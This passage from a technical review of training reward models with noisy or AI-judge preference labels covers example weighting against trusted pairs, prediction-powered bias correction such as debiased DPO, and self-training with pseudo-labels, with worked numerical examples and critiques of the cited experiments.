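With 155,577 noisy pairs in batches of 128, a pass takes about 1,200 steps and a segment about 120. A metagradient through the whole pass would follow each pair's effect for longer, but would allow only one update of the pairs' weights per pass instead of ten. Very short segments worked much worse, which Driss and colleagues suggest may explain some earlier disappointing results with weighting. In their comparison with data selection, each update changed a pair's weight by a fixed 0.1. Since a pair appears once per pass, ten passes can move its weight from 1 to anywhere between 0 and 2.

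### Results on Arena votes

The noisy pairs were Arena votes, and the trusted pairs covered science, mathematics and coding (STEM). With a reward model of half a billion parameters, weighting lowered the loss on held-out STEM pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that scores all answers equally has a loss of 0.693, so by this measure the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. Driss and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

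Weighting also achieved a lower loss than attribution-based selection, which estimates how much each training pair contributes to the trusted loss, keeps the highest-scoring share and discards the rest. The best selection method, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting. On three other sets of noisy pairs, weighting's loss was lower by 0.025 to 0.033.

Selection did badly when it discarded many pairs. Keeping only the top 10% gave losses between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. One likely reason is that selection introduced its own length bias. The shorter answer won 40% of all votes but 81% of those kept by TracIn, another selection method. The procedure also repeated the kept pairs to fill the original number of training steps, which may have encouraged memorising.

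Attribution scores may be more useful for finding errors than for discarding data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the scores can reveal labellers' biases in preference data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used them to filter one small dataset, and found that a version based on gradient similarity, which takes less compute, was better at finding helpful pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

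Another experiment combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The unweighted mixture did worse than the human votes alone, but weighting the examples made it better than either source. The trusted pairs were curated Arena votes on specialist prompts, which gave the human labels an advantage because they came from the same kind of voter. Gemini agreed with Arena's voters on 68% of pairs, and some of the disagreements may have been the voters' mistakes. The experiment shows that AI labels can help predict users' votes, but it does not test whether they help predict expert verdicts.

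The trusted loss can differ in form from the training loss. Driss and colleagues also chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's voters. On held-out chatbots, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) rose from 0.54 without weights to 0.63 with them. Weights that minimised the ordinary loss on the target set gave 0.57, and training the reward model directly for rank correlation gave 0.33.

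### A rule for new pairs and larger models

Separate weights are useless for pairs collected later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes a weight from the text:

weight = log(1 + exp(a · features + b))

The features are 4,608 numbers that an existing language model produces to represent the prompt and the two answers, and the formula keeps every weight positive. The rule has only 4,609 adjustable numbers, however many pairs there are. Its test loss was close to that of separate weights when both were learned on about 45,000 votes. *DataRater* (2025) learns a similar rule for training data in general, and in a toy example its weights tracked how badly each piece of text was corrupted.

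Driss and colleagues then applied the rule unchanged to all 155,577 votes. They had learned it with the half-billion-parameter model, but they also used it to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Weighted training beat unweighted training at every size. In the chatbot-ranking task, a rule learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the rank correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, compared with 0.925 for separate weights. A developer can therefore do the compute-heavy calculation once, on a small model and part of the data.

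### Dividing the trusted pairs between two uses

A trusted pair used to set weights cannot also serve as an independent training example. Driss and colleagues compared these uses by combining 33,000 Arena votes with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 6,796 trusted STEM pairs. For each amount, they tried adding all the selected pairs to the training data, using all of them to set weights, and using 250 to set weights while training on the rest. The last option had the lowest test loss for all four amounts.

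This fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that going beyond 100 clean images brought no gain. A few hundred trusted pairs may be enough to determine which way to move the weights, after which another correct training example helps more. The weights can also give more influence to the trusted pairs in the training data, which would otherwise make up only 5% to 17% of the total.

Driss and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that weighting beats fine-tuning. But the unweighted option mixed the trusted pairs in with the votes, which is weaker than training on the trusted pairs last. The experiment therefore supports keeping some trusted pairs for setting weights, but it doesn't show that weighting beats a well-tuned final stage. The smallest number of trusted pairs it tested was also about 1,700, more than the 1,000 in the running example.

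### Can weighting remove a bias that fine-tuning cannot?

Driss and colleagues prove that it can in a simplified model, with these premises:

- The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. It has two main features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones, so it can fit any set of labels exactly.
- The correct label depends only on the first main feature.
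- About half the noisy labels are correct. The others are wrong by a fixed amount, upwards or downwards according to the sign of the second main feature.
- At least four trusted examples are available, all correct. Their number stays fixed while the noisy set grows without limit.
- Weighting means trying every possible subset of a given size, less than half the noisy set, and keeping the one whose fitted model has the lowest trusted loss.
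- Fine-tuning means fitting all the noisy examples, or a random subset, and then training on the trusted ones until the model fits them perfectly.

Under these premises, the expected error falls to zero with weighting but not with fine-tuning. Training on the noisy labels makes the regression use the second main feature. Fine-tuning corrects only part of this mistake, because it can also fit the trusted examples by adjusting the irrelevant features. Weighting can avoid the mistake entirely by selecting a subset of the noisy examples whose labels are correct.

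The error that survives fine-tuning may be tiny. Let m be the number of trusted examples and λ the combined variance of the irrelevant features, where each main feature has a variance of 1. The proof shows that fine-tuning leaves at least a share (λ/(λ + m))² of the original squared error. With 1,000 trusted examples, that share is about one millionth if λ = 1 and a quarter if λ = 1,000. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if the model can easily fit the trusted examples through irrelevant features. A large language model can, since it can memorise 1,000 pairs, but developers fine-tune at a low learning rate and stop early to prevent the perfect fit that the proof assumes.

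The assumption of an ideal optimiser departs even further from practice. Although there are many subsets to try, the proof rules out a bad subset doing well on four trusted examples by luck. This is because, in the limit, the fitted models differ in only two coefficients that affect predictions, and four examples are enough to compare those. A language model's predictions can differ in far more ways, so its weights can fit a small trusted set by luck. Driss and colleagues also say the theorems do not show that a metagradient method would find the best subset.

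Finally, weighting can only adjust how much each existing label counts. If a judge always picked the longer answer, no non-negative weighting of its labels could teach the model to recognize when a shorter answer is better.

### Objections

Weights may lose their effect if training goes on too long. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that very large networks trained with weights end up close to networks trained without them. A network that can fit every label will eventually do so whether a label has weight 0.1 or 10. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, reply that the proof assumes every weight stays above zero, whereas a trusted set can push the weights of wrong labels to exactly zero. In their analysis, this filtering lasts only until the loss on the trusted set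 becomes small. The signal that sets the weights then fades, and wrong labels can regain influence. Their proof covers very wide networks and examples that separate cleanly by class, but its practical advice to stop early matches *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), which reports that early stopping preserves the effect of weights. Driss and colleagues make only one pass over the data before resetting the model, which gives it little opportunity to memorise labels.

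The computation for weighting is affordable. With 77,000 votes, weighting needed 58 GPU-hours to become competitive with methods that use less computation. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $175, the price of 35 expert labels in the running example. Repeating the calculation for a much larger reward model would cost far more, so transfer from small models matters.

Overfitting is more serious, because there can be far more weights than trusted pairs. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 specialist votes to set 155,577 weights, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones improved the fit to those votes while making predictions on new pairs worse. They saw the same problem with several other mixtures. To limit it, they held back 100 pairs and used the loss on those to choose when to stop. An accuracy measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of almost five percentage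 points, so only large differences can be detected. The text-based rule has fewer adjustable numbers (4,609), but still more than the 1,000 trusted labels in the running example.

A low weight can also mean that an example is irrelevant to the trusted pairs, not that its label is wrong. If all the trusted pairs are technical, a correct vote about a poem may get a low weight because it doesn't help the model on technical pairs. Driss and colleagues prove that choosing examples can help even when every noisy label is correct. The improvement on STEM pairs could therefore come mostly from emphasising technical votes. There is some evidence that weights also reflect quality. When Driss and colleagues added 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights of those pairs fell during training.

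Inspecting the weights may not show which effect is at work. When each label for the shorter answer is counted five times in the running example, the average weight is 1.70 for the judge's wrong labels and 1.68 for its correct ones, even though the weighted model ranks every pair correctly. A more reliable check is to replace each pair's weight with the average for its topic and train again. If the new model does equally well on held-back trusted pairs, the weights helped only by emphasizing certain topics.

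## Measuring the bias of cheap labels and subtracting it

If some pairs have both a trusted and a noisy label, a developer can use them to measure how far the judge's mistakes shift the training loss, then subtract that shift. This method counts every noisy label equally, which example weighting does not, and unlike correction with flip rates, it doesn't require a model of when the judge errs.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions, and want confidence intervals that stay valid however bad the predictions are. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages, which they called the "difference estimator".

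### Correcting an average

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to know in what share of pairs the longer answer is better. The true share is 0.70, and the judge is the length-biased one. The expected results are:

1. On the 20,000 pairs that only the judge labelled, it picks the longer answer 83% of the time.
2. On the 1,000 doubly labelled pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 83% of the time and the expert 70% of the time. The measured gap is 0.13.
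3. Subtracting the gap gives 0.83 − 0.13 = 0.70.

Pooling all the labels would give 0.82. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that pooling makes the same kind of correction, but far too small a one. Pooling replaces the judge's label with the expert's on 1,000 of the 21,000 pairs, which removes 1/21 of the bias. The full correction treats those 1,000 pairs as a sample of all 21,000, so its adjustment is 21 times as large.

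### Correcting a loss

The same subtraction works for the loss of a reward model:

corrected loss = (average loss on the judge's labels, over the N noisy pairs) − (average of [loss on the judge's label − loss on the expert's label], over the n doubly labelled pairs)

To prove that this is unbiased for any fixed reward model, let J be the model's expected loss on the judge's label for a random pair, and let T be its expected loss on the expert's label.

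1. The first average has expectation J.
2. If the doubly labelled pairs are a random sample from the same pool, the second average has expectation J − T.
3. The corrected loss therefore has expectation J − (J − T) = T.

The proof holds however accurate the judge is, but only for the loss of a fixed reward model, averaged over repeated samples. In any one sample the corrected loss is somewhat off, and training favors parameters for which this error makes the loss look low.

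Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust, a term from research on missing data. Here the missing data are the expert's labels on 20,000 pairs. A developer can fill them in with predictions, or give more weight to the labelled pairs that resemble the unlabelled ones. Each method works if its predictions or weights are right. The corrected loss can use both methods, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its expectation is correct if either the predictions or the weights are. When the developer picks the expert's pairs at random, the right weights all equal one, so the guarantee holds for any judge.

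### What the judge's labels are worth

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The correction replaces the sampling error of the expert's labels with the sampling error of the measured gap, which is smaller only if the judge usually agrees with the expert. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

loss = (expert loss on the n pairs) + λ × (judge loss on the N pairs − judge loss on the n pairs)

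The bracket has expectation zero, so any λ keeps the loss unbiased. With λ = 0 the judge drops out, and λ = 1 is the plain correction. For an average, the λ with the smallest variance is

λ = covariance of the judge's and expert's labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's labels]

The developer can estimate both quantities from the data. For the length-biased judge they are 0.084 and 0.141, so λ is 0.57. The table shows how precisely each method estimates the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, and how many expert labels would give the same precision on their own.

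| Method | Standard error, length-biased judge | Equivalent expert labels | Standard error, random-error judge | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.0145 | 1,000 | 0.0145 | 1,000 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 0.0138 | 1,104 | 0.0143 | 1,023 |
| Tuned correction | 0.0127 | 1,293 | 0.0121 | 1,440 |

With tuning, adding the length-biased judge's labels helps about as much as collecting 29% more expert labels. Those 293 extra expert labels would cost $1,465, not much more than the $1,050 the developer spent on the judge's labels.

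More judge labels would hardly help. Even with an unlimited supply, the tuned correction multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the expert's. This limit is 1.31 for the length-biased judge, whose ρ is 0.49, and 1.47 for the random-error judge. It would be 4.6 for a judge with only 5% random errors, so the correction helps substantially only when the judge is already good.

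Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this correlation determines the most expert labels a developer can save when estimating how well a model performs. They also show that the agreement rate, which papers usually report, is a poor substitute. Both judges in the table agree with the expert on 80% of pairs. A judge that always picked the longer answer would agree on 70%, but its labels would save nothing because a constant verdict is uncorrelated with the expert's.

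Their main theorem is that when a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer training a new policy to outperform existing models will often have a judge that is no better than the policy.

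### From an average to a reward model

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the correction has a simple form. When the judge and the expert agree on a pair, the two losses are equal and the gap is zero. When they disagree, the gap is exactly d, the score of the expert's winner minus the score of the other answer. With λ = 1, this gives

corrected loss = (average loss on the judge's labels) − (sum of d over the disagreements) / n

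The correction therefore comes entirely from about 200 disagreements. They occur where the judge is biased, so the correction works even if nobody identifies length as the cause. When the shorter answer is better, the judge picks the longer one 55% of the time. The measured gap is also 55 points, so the corrected target for the longer answer is 0%. When the longer answer is better, the judge picks it 95% of the time, and adding the missing 5 points gives a target of 100%. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of pair apart will rank both correctly.

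Rare biases remain a problem, as they do with fine-tuning, because a gap measured on only ten or so trusted pairs is right on average but too noisy to help much.

The 29% figure also does not transfer directly to a reward model, where the relevant correlation is between gradients. In the formulas of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the gain over using trusted labels alone grows with the correlation between the gradients from true labels and those from predicted labels. At the best parameters, a pair's gradient is proportional to the difference between its label and the model's predicted probability. If the reward model can represent the experts' preferences exactly, this difference is due only to chance, such as which of two disagreeing experts happened to label the pair. A judge reading the same two answers cannot predict this, so the gradients are uncorrelated, the best λ is zero, and with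 enough trusted data the judge's labels add nothing.

The judge can still help if the reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences, or if there are too few trusted labels for these large-sample formulas to apply. The second condition probably holds for most large reward models trained on 1,000 trusted pairs. But then the formulas don't predict the size of the gain, and only experiments can measure it.

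### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the plain correction to the DPO loss and call the result debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO).

They also allow for trusted pairs whose answers came from a different model, as happens when a developer reuses an old human-labelled dataset. The gap measured on old answers may not hold for new ones, so they multiply each doubly labelled pair's gap by

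weight = [P_new(answer 1) / P_old(answer 1)] × [P_new(answer 2) / P_old(answer 2)]

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the models behind the noisy and trusted sets would write that answer. A pair that the new model is likelier to produce counts for more.

These weights can become very large for long answers. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability just 2% higher than the old model does, the ratio for the answer is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If the same is true of both answers in a pair, the pair's weight is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,750. A few pairs then dominate the correction. For example, if 10 of 1,000 trusted pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the correction is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted pairs.

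Capping the weights makes the correction steadier but brings back some of the bias. Weighting can't correct for answers that the old model would never have written, because the trusted set contains none of them. The formula adjusts only for differences in the answers, so if the trusted prompts are all about mathematics and the noisy ones are not, the developer needs another weight for the prompts. Having the expert label a random sample of the current pool is much simpler, because every weight then equals one.

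### The disagreement bound

Xia and colleagues prove that the reward DDPO's policy loses, compared with the best available policy, is at most a constant times

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated weights)

Here v measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can choose from, and ν is the rate at which the judge and the humans disagree. The constant grows as the divergence penalty weakens and as the two sets of answers overlap less. The proof assumes that the set of policies contains the best one and that the ratios in the weights stay within fixed limits.

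In the running example ν is 0.2. If we leave out v, the first term is 0.007 and the second is 0.014. The third is zero because the expert's pairs are a random sample. Doubling the judge labels would lower the total by about 10%, and doubling the expert labels would lower it by about 20%.

The bound helps identify what limits accuracy, but it overstates how much a judge helps. With trusted labels alone, the corresponding term would be √(v/n), so a disagreement rate of 0.2 seems to make 1,000 trusted labels as good as 5,000. The exact calculation for the average showed that they were equivalent to at most 1,440 with either judge, even with tuning. The bound's estimate is too high because it compares ν with 1, while the variance of a yes-or-no label is never more than 0.25. For an average, the plain correction improves on trusted labels alone only if the variance of the gap is below the variance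 of the trusted labels.

### How well debiased DPO worked

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels on a random fifth of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on this mixture and with DPO trained on all the true labels. For the sentiment task, writing positive film reviews, the "true" labels came from GPT-4o mini. A fourth test used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters as the judge and one with 30 billion as the expert. The table gives win rates in percent, which cannot be compared across rows because the opponents and evaluators differ.

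| Task | Naive mixing | DDPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO closed most of the gap in every test. But the first three tests did not involve systematic error, and correcting such error is the main reason to use the method. Random flips mainly shrink the score differences, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. A weaker divergence penalty might therefore have recovered part of the lost performance.

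The fourth test is more realistic. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs, and a small model's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. DDPO recovered about 60% of the gap, compared with 77% to 93% in the other tests. However, the 30-billion-parameter model also judged the final answers, so the test measured how well the policy learned that model's preferences.

Xia and colleagues do not report DPO trained on the trusted fifth alone, so their results do not show whether the noisy labels helped. For the random flips, there is reason to doubt that they did. When the true average is one half and 40% of the noisy labels are randomly flipped, the plain correction estimates that average with almost twice the variance of the trusted labels alone. Even with the best λ, the noisy labels would help only as much as having about 3% more trusted labels. A policy is more complicated than an average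 and may learn other things from noisy pairs, but a direct comparison is needed to show whether it does.

### Debiased identity preference optimisation

Xia and colleagues also correct a method that doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus the divergence penalty. Their debiased version, DIPO, repeats these steps:

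1. Sample new answers from the current policy and the reference model, and have the judge compare them.
2. On the human-labelled pairs, compute how much the judge's verdicts differ from the human ones. Weight each pair by how likely the current policy and the reference model are to produce its two answers.
3. Subtract this estimated bias from the judge's average verdict, and update the policy to raise the result.

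The main theoretical advantage is that the largest error term depends on the product of the judge's error and the error in the weights, so it is close to zero if either error is. The disadvantages are that the method needs the judge throughout training and that the weights keep changing as the policy moves away from the human-labelled answers.

On film reviews, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons, compared with 79.9% for IPO on the mixed labels and 96.4% for IPO on all true labels. A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate from the human labels alone, which lowers the judge's share of the total, much as a smaller λ would. It beat DIPO in all seven comparisons, with win rates of 89.6% on film reviews and 77.6% on summaries, where DIPO won 71.7%. This suggests that the correction should get less than full weight, as the calculation for the average would predict. But DIPO+ adds the two estimates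 instead of averaging them, so unless β changes too, the divergence penalty counts for half as much, which may explain part of the gain.

### Debiased DPO for image models

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same corrected loss on image generators, and they did include a model trained on the trusted labels alone. They used 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets, with human labels on 1,250 pairs. A vision-language model, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, labelled the rest. The table gives the average PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images.

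| Generator and dataset | 1,250 human labels alone | Naive mixing | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, the corrected loss did about as well as training on four times as many human labels. The HPDv2 rows are less informative because even the full set of human labels improved the score there by at most 0.05.

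Another test replaced the judge with CLIP, an image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels were close to random. On FiFA, naive mixing with CLIP's labels lowered SD1.5's score to 21.46, while DeDPO reached 21.90. This is good evidence that the correction protects against a useless judge. But 21.90 is also higher than the 21.76 from human labels alone, and random labels cannot supply information about preferences, so some of DeDPO's advantage on SD1.5 must come from something else, perhaps the strength of its updates. On SDXL, DeDPO with CLIP as judge scored 22.57, the same as human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

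Pham and colleagues also held the number of human labels at about 1,200 and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs. Naive mixing peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. The extra AI labels did not hurt DeDPO but barely helped it, as one would expect when the trusted set limits the precision of the correction.

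### Negative terms and too few trusted labels

Like backward correction, the corrected loss has negative terms, so a large network can lower it by inflating score differences on pairs it has memorised. In the running example, each extra point of d on a disagreement lowers the loss by 1/1,000. A single noisy pair can raise the loss by at most 1/20,000 per point, so it takes at least 20 similar noisy pairs to offset one disagreement. In a model with a few features, many noisy pairs share those features and do offset it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for logistic regression, which includes Bradley-Terry models with linear scores, the loss stays convex for any λ from 0 to 1. It therefore has no misleading local minima, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

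Pham and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of labels. Write a label as 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if the second does. Their loss is then equivalent to ordinary training in which each doubly labelled pair has the target

judge's label + (total pairs / trusted pairs) × (expert's label − judge's label)

When the trusted and cheap labels disagree on a pair, the pair's target is 4 or −3 if a quarter of the pairs are trusted. The target is 21 or −20 if 1,000 of 21,000 pairs are trusted, and 420 or −419 if only 50 are. A predicted probability can't reach any of these targets because it must lie between 0 and 1, so training never stops pushing the scores toward them.

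Zhu and colleagues found that training became unstable when they minimised the corrected loss directly. They solved this by starting with the predicted labels alone and gradually phasing in the correction. In image classification with 20% of the labels trusted, this raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over ordinary mixing. With a smaller dataset and only one trusted image per class, accuracy was 2.75%, compared with 2.73% for mixing. For detecting objects in driving scenes, they added the correction only in the last pass over the data, which is close to training on trusted labels last. A reward-model developer could also use a smaller λ and hold back some trusted pairs to decide when to stop training, though a smaller λ only slows the runaway scores.

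The correction also fails if the judge has already learned from the trusted pairs, because it will then agree with the expert more often on those pairs than elsewhere, and the measured gap will be too small. For this reason, Pham and colleagues prefer labels from an independent judge to labels from the model being trained. On SDXL with FiFA, the correction added 0.22 to the PickScore with the independent judge's labels, but only 0.02 with the model's own. A developer can still tune the judge on half of the trusted pairs and measure the gap on the other half.

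### Fitting the judge's bias alongside the reward

Most of the preference experiments so far train policies directly. For separate reward models, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the bias as part of the model instead of subtracting it from the loss. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the two kinds of label follow different formulas:

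P(human prefers A) = sigmoid(reward difference)

P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(reward difference + judge's deviation)

The deviation is also a weighted sum of features, and the method fits both sets of weights together. Because every term is part of an ordinary likelihood, there are no negative losses. But the developer has to choose features that can represent the judge's bias, or learn them from earlier data. Du and colleagues show that errors at this step can cancel the method's advantage.

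In this model, if length is a feature of both the reward and the deviation, the judge's verdicts reveal only the sum of the two length weights. We therefore have to estimate how much people care about length from the trusted labels alone. The verdicts can still help us estimate the weights of features on which the judge is not biased.

Du and colleagues tested the approach on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges. Their main result was a 29.1% lower loss from imperfect policy choices. The method they compared against used the same final fit, so the improvement comes from choosing better pairs to label. They warn that a judge whose errors cancel out on randomly chosen pairs can become biased once the developer stops choosing pairs at random.

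In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the subtraction itself with Bradley-Terry scores, although their model scores each chatbot rather than each answer. They tune a separate λ for every pair of chatbots, so a judge can have a lot of weight in one comparison and none in another. With enough data, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. A reward-model developer could similarly tune λ by topic, if each topic had enough trusted pairs.

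All these methods measure the judge's bias. A developer without trusted labels could instead assume a bias and, for example, remove any preference for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality, but did harm where better answers tended to be longer. On Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, the share of the two best answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The same would happen in the running example, where the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. The developer should remove only the judge's excess preference for length, and needs trusted labels to measure that excess.

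## Spreading trusted labels to unlabelled pairs

The methods so far all need a noisy label on every pair in the large set, but self-training does not. The developer trains a reward model on the trusted pairs, uses it to label a pool of unlabelled pairs, and then trains on those labels as well. Researchers call these pseudo-labels because they come from the model being trained. In the running example, the pool could be the 20,000 pairs without the judge's verdicts, or new pairs that the policy generates.

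### The self-training loop

1. Train a reward model on the trusted pairs.
2. Score both answers in every pool pair. The pseudo-label favours the answer with the higher score.
3. Keep the pseudo-label only if the model's predicted probability for it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.
4. Train a new model on the trusted pairs and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, usually for a few rounds.

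A pseudo-label contains no new judgement about the pair. If the training target were the model's own predicted probability, the gradient would be zero. Rounding a prediction of 0.9 up to a definite win produces a gradient, but on that pair it only widens a score difference the model already had.

Any improvement in ranking must therefore come from the effect on other pairs. Suppose the trusted labels have taught the model to spot arithmetic errors but not vague reasoning. If answers in the pool with arithmetic errors also tend to be vague, the pseudo-labels teach the model to give vague answers lower scores, which helps it rank pairs that involve no arithmetic. The model likewise learns to give short answers lower scores if the answers with arithmetic errors tend to be short.

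*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) shows when a classifier trained on pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the model that produced them. Its main assumption, called expansion, is roughly that any small group of items in a class has more items of the same class close by. Training must also push the model to give neighbouring items the same label. Items with wrong pseudo-labels then tend to have correctly labelled neighbours, so training can correct the errors. A length bias undermines this argument because the neighbours of a good short answer are other good short answers, which the biased model also gets wrong.

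The threshold is meant to keep errors rare. If the model's probabilities are accurate, pseudo-labels above 0.8 are wrong less than 20% of the time. The threshold also drops pairs on which careful readers would split, where a definite label would record an even split as full agreement. It does not remove errors the model makes with high confidence.

Data augmentation creates neighbours for a labelled pair. The developer alters the pair in a way that should not change which response is better, and trains on the altered version with the same label. An alteration can also target a known bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds pairs in which a response altered to show a suspect feature, such as extra length, is labelled worse than its counterpart. These pairs do add new information, because they record the developer's judgement that the feature deserves no credit.

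### How a preference for length feeds itself

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its length and its accuracy, each multiplied by a parameter equal to 1. In pool pair P, one answer is 3 units longer and 1 unit less accurate than the other. The model scores it 2 points higher, so it is 88% confident in the worse answer, and the wrong pseudo-label passes a threshold of 0.8. In pair Q, one answer is 1 unit shorter and 2 units more accurate than the other. The model correctly scores it 1 point higher, but with only 73% confidence, so the threshold discards the pair. The table shows the effect of training the model on P's pseudo-label with a learning rate of 1.

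| Training steps | Length parameter | Accuracy parameter | Confidence in P's worse answer | Confidence in Q's better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 96% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.84 | 97% | 55% |
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.79 | 98% | 49% |

After four steps the model also ranks Q wrongly. Trusted pairs in the same batches would counteract these updates, but the pseudo-labels can outnumber them many times over.

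The first model can learn to prefer longer answers even from an expert who is always right, because the longer answer really is better in 70% of pairs. Suppose it has learned this preference, along with a signal of quality that points to the better answer 80% of the time. When the signal points to the longer answer, the model is 90% confident in that answer. When the signal points to the shorter one, the model is only 63% confident, because length counts against it. A confidence threshold of 0.8 then keeps 12,400 of the 20,000 pairs, and all of their pseudo-labels favour the longer answer.

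About 11,200 of those labels are correct, so a spot check would find 90% accuracy, better than either AI judge. But always picking the longer answer would match about 98% of the labels in the next round, expert labels and pseudo-labels combined, so training would teach the new model little else. A developer can catch the problem by comparing the share of pseudo-labels that favour the longer answer (here 100%) with the share among trusted labels (70%). Using separate thresholds for labels that favour longer answers and labels that favour shorter ones would restore the balance, although the pseudo-labels favouring shorter answers would be right only 63% of the time.

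In the worst case, the loop continues until the model's outputs fully match its own pseudo-labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using its most common answer to each problem as the pseudo-label. Almost all of these pseudo-labels were wrong, and as the share of sampled answers matching them rose towards 100%, accuracy fell to zero. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of such collapses, and uses a small number of new labels to correct the most harmful ones. Both papers study policies rather than reward models, but the feedback loop is the same.

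Several methods filter pseudo-labels by more than one model's confidence at one moment:

- Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model that selects data by its own loss keeps the labels that fit its errors, which is why they have two models select for each other.
- *LEASE* (2024) requires low uncertainty as well as high confidence.
- *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the model's current verdict with the average of its verdicts in earlier rounds.
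- *GRAM-R²* (2025) has a model write out reasons for each pseudo-label, then removes unreliable labels and poor reasons.

These filters should remove errors that vary between models or rounds. They probably won't remove a preference for longer responses, because models trained on the same pairs tend to share it and it persists from one round to the next.

Changing the pool of unlabelled pairs may work better. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves, in a simplified setting, that self-training can unlearn a misleading feature if that feature is independent of the true label in the unlabelled data and the first classifier is reasonably accurate. Length rarely happens to be independent of the true label, but a developer could build a pool of pairs whose answers are equally long. In the two-parameter model above, training on such pairs raises the accuracy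 parameter and does not change the length parameter.

### From simulated robots to language models

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) applied self-training to agents that learn from comparisons of short behaviour clips. A program replaced the human teacher and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The unlabelled clips came from existing recordings of the agent's past behaviour, so no extra data collection was needed. The confidence threshold for accepting a predicted label was 0.99 or 0.999, far stricter than is usual for language models. For augmentation, they cropped each clip at random, assuming that a teacher would still prefer the same one.

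On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, an agent trained with 400 comparisons matched one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method this work built on, needed 2,500 comparisons. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved performance, and combining them improved it further. Lowering the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to 0.95 hurt performance, as did replacing cropping with random noise. However, the teacher in these experiments never made a mistake, and cropping has no obvious equivalent for text, because cutting a sentence from an answer may remove the one error that decided the comparison.

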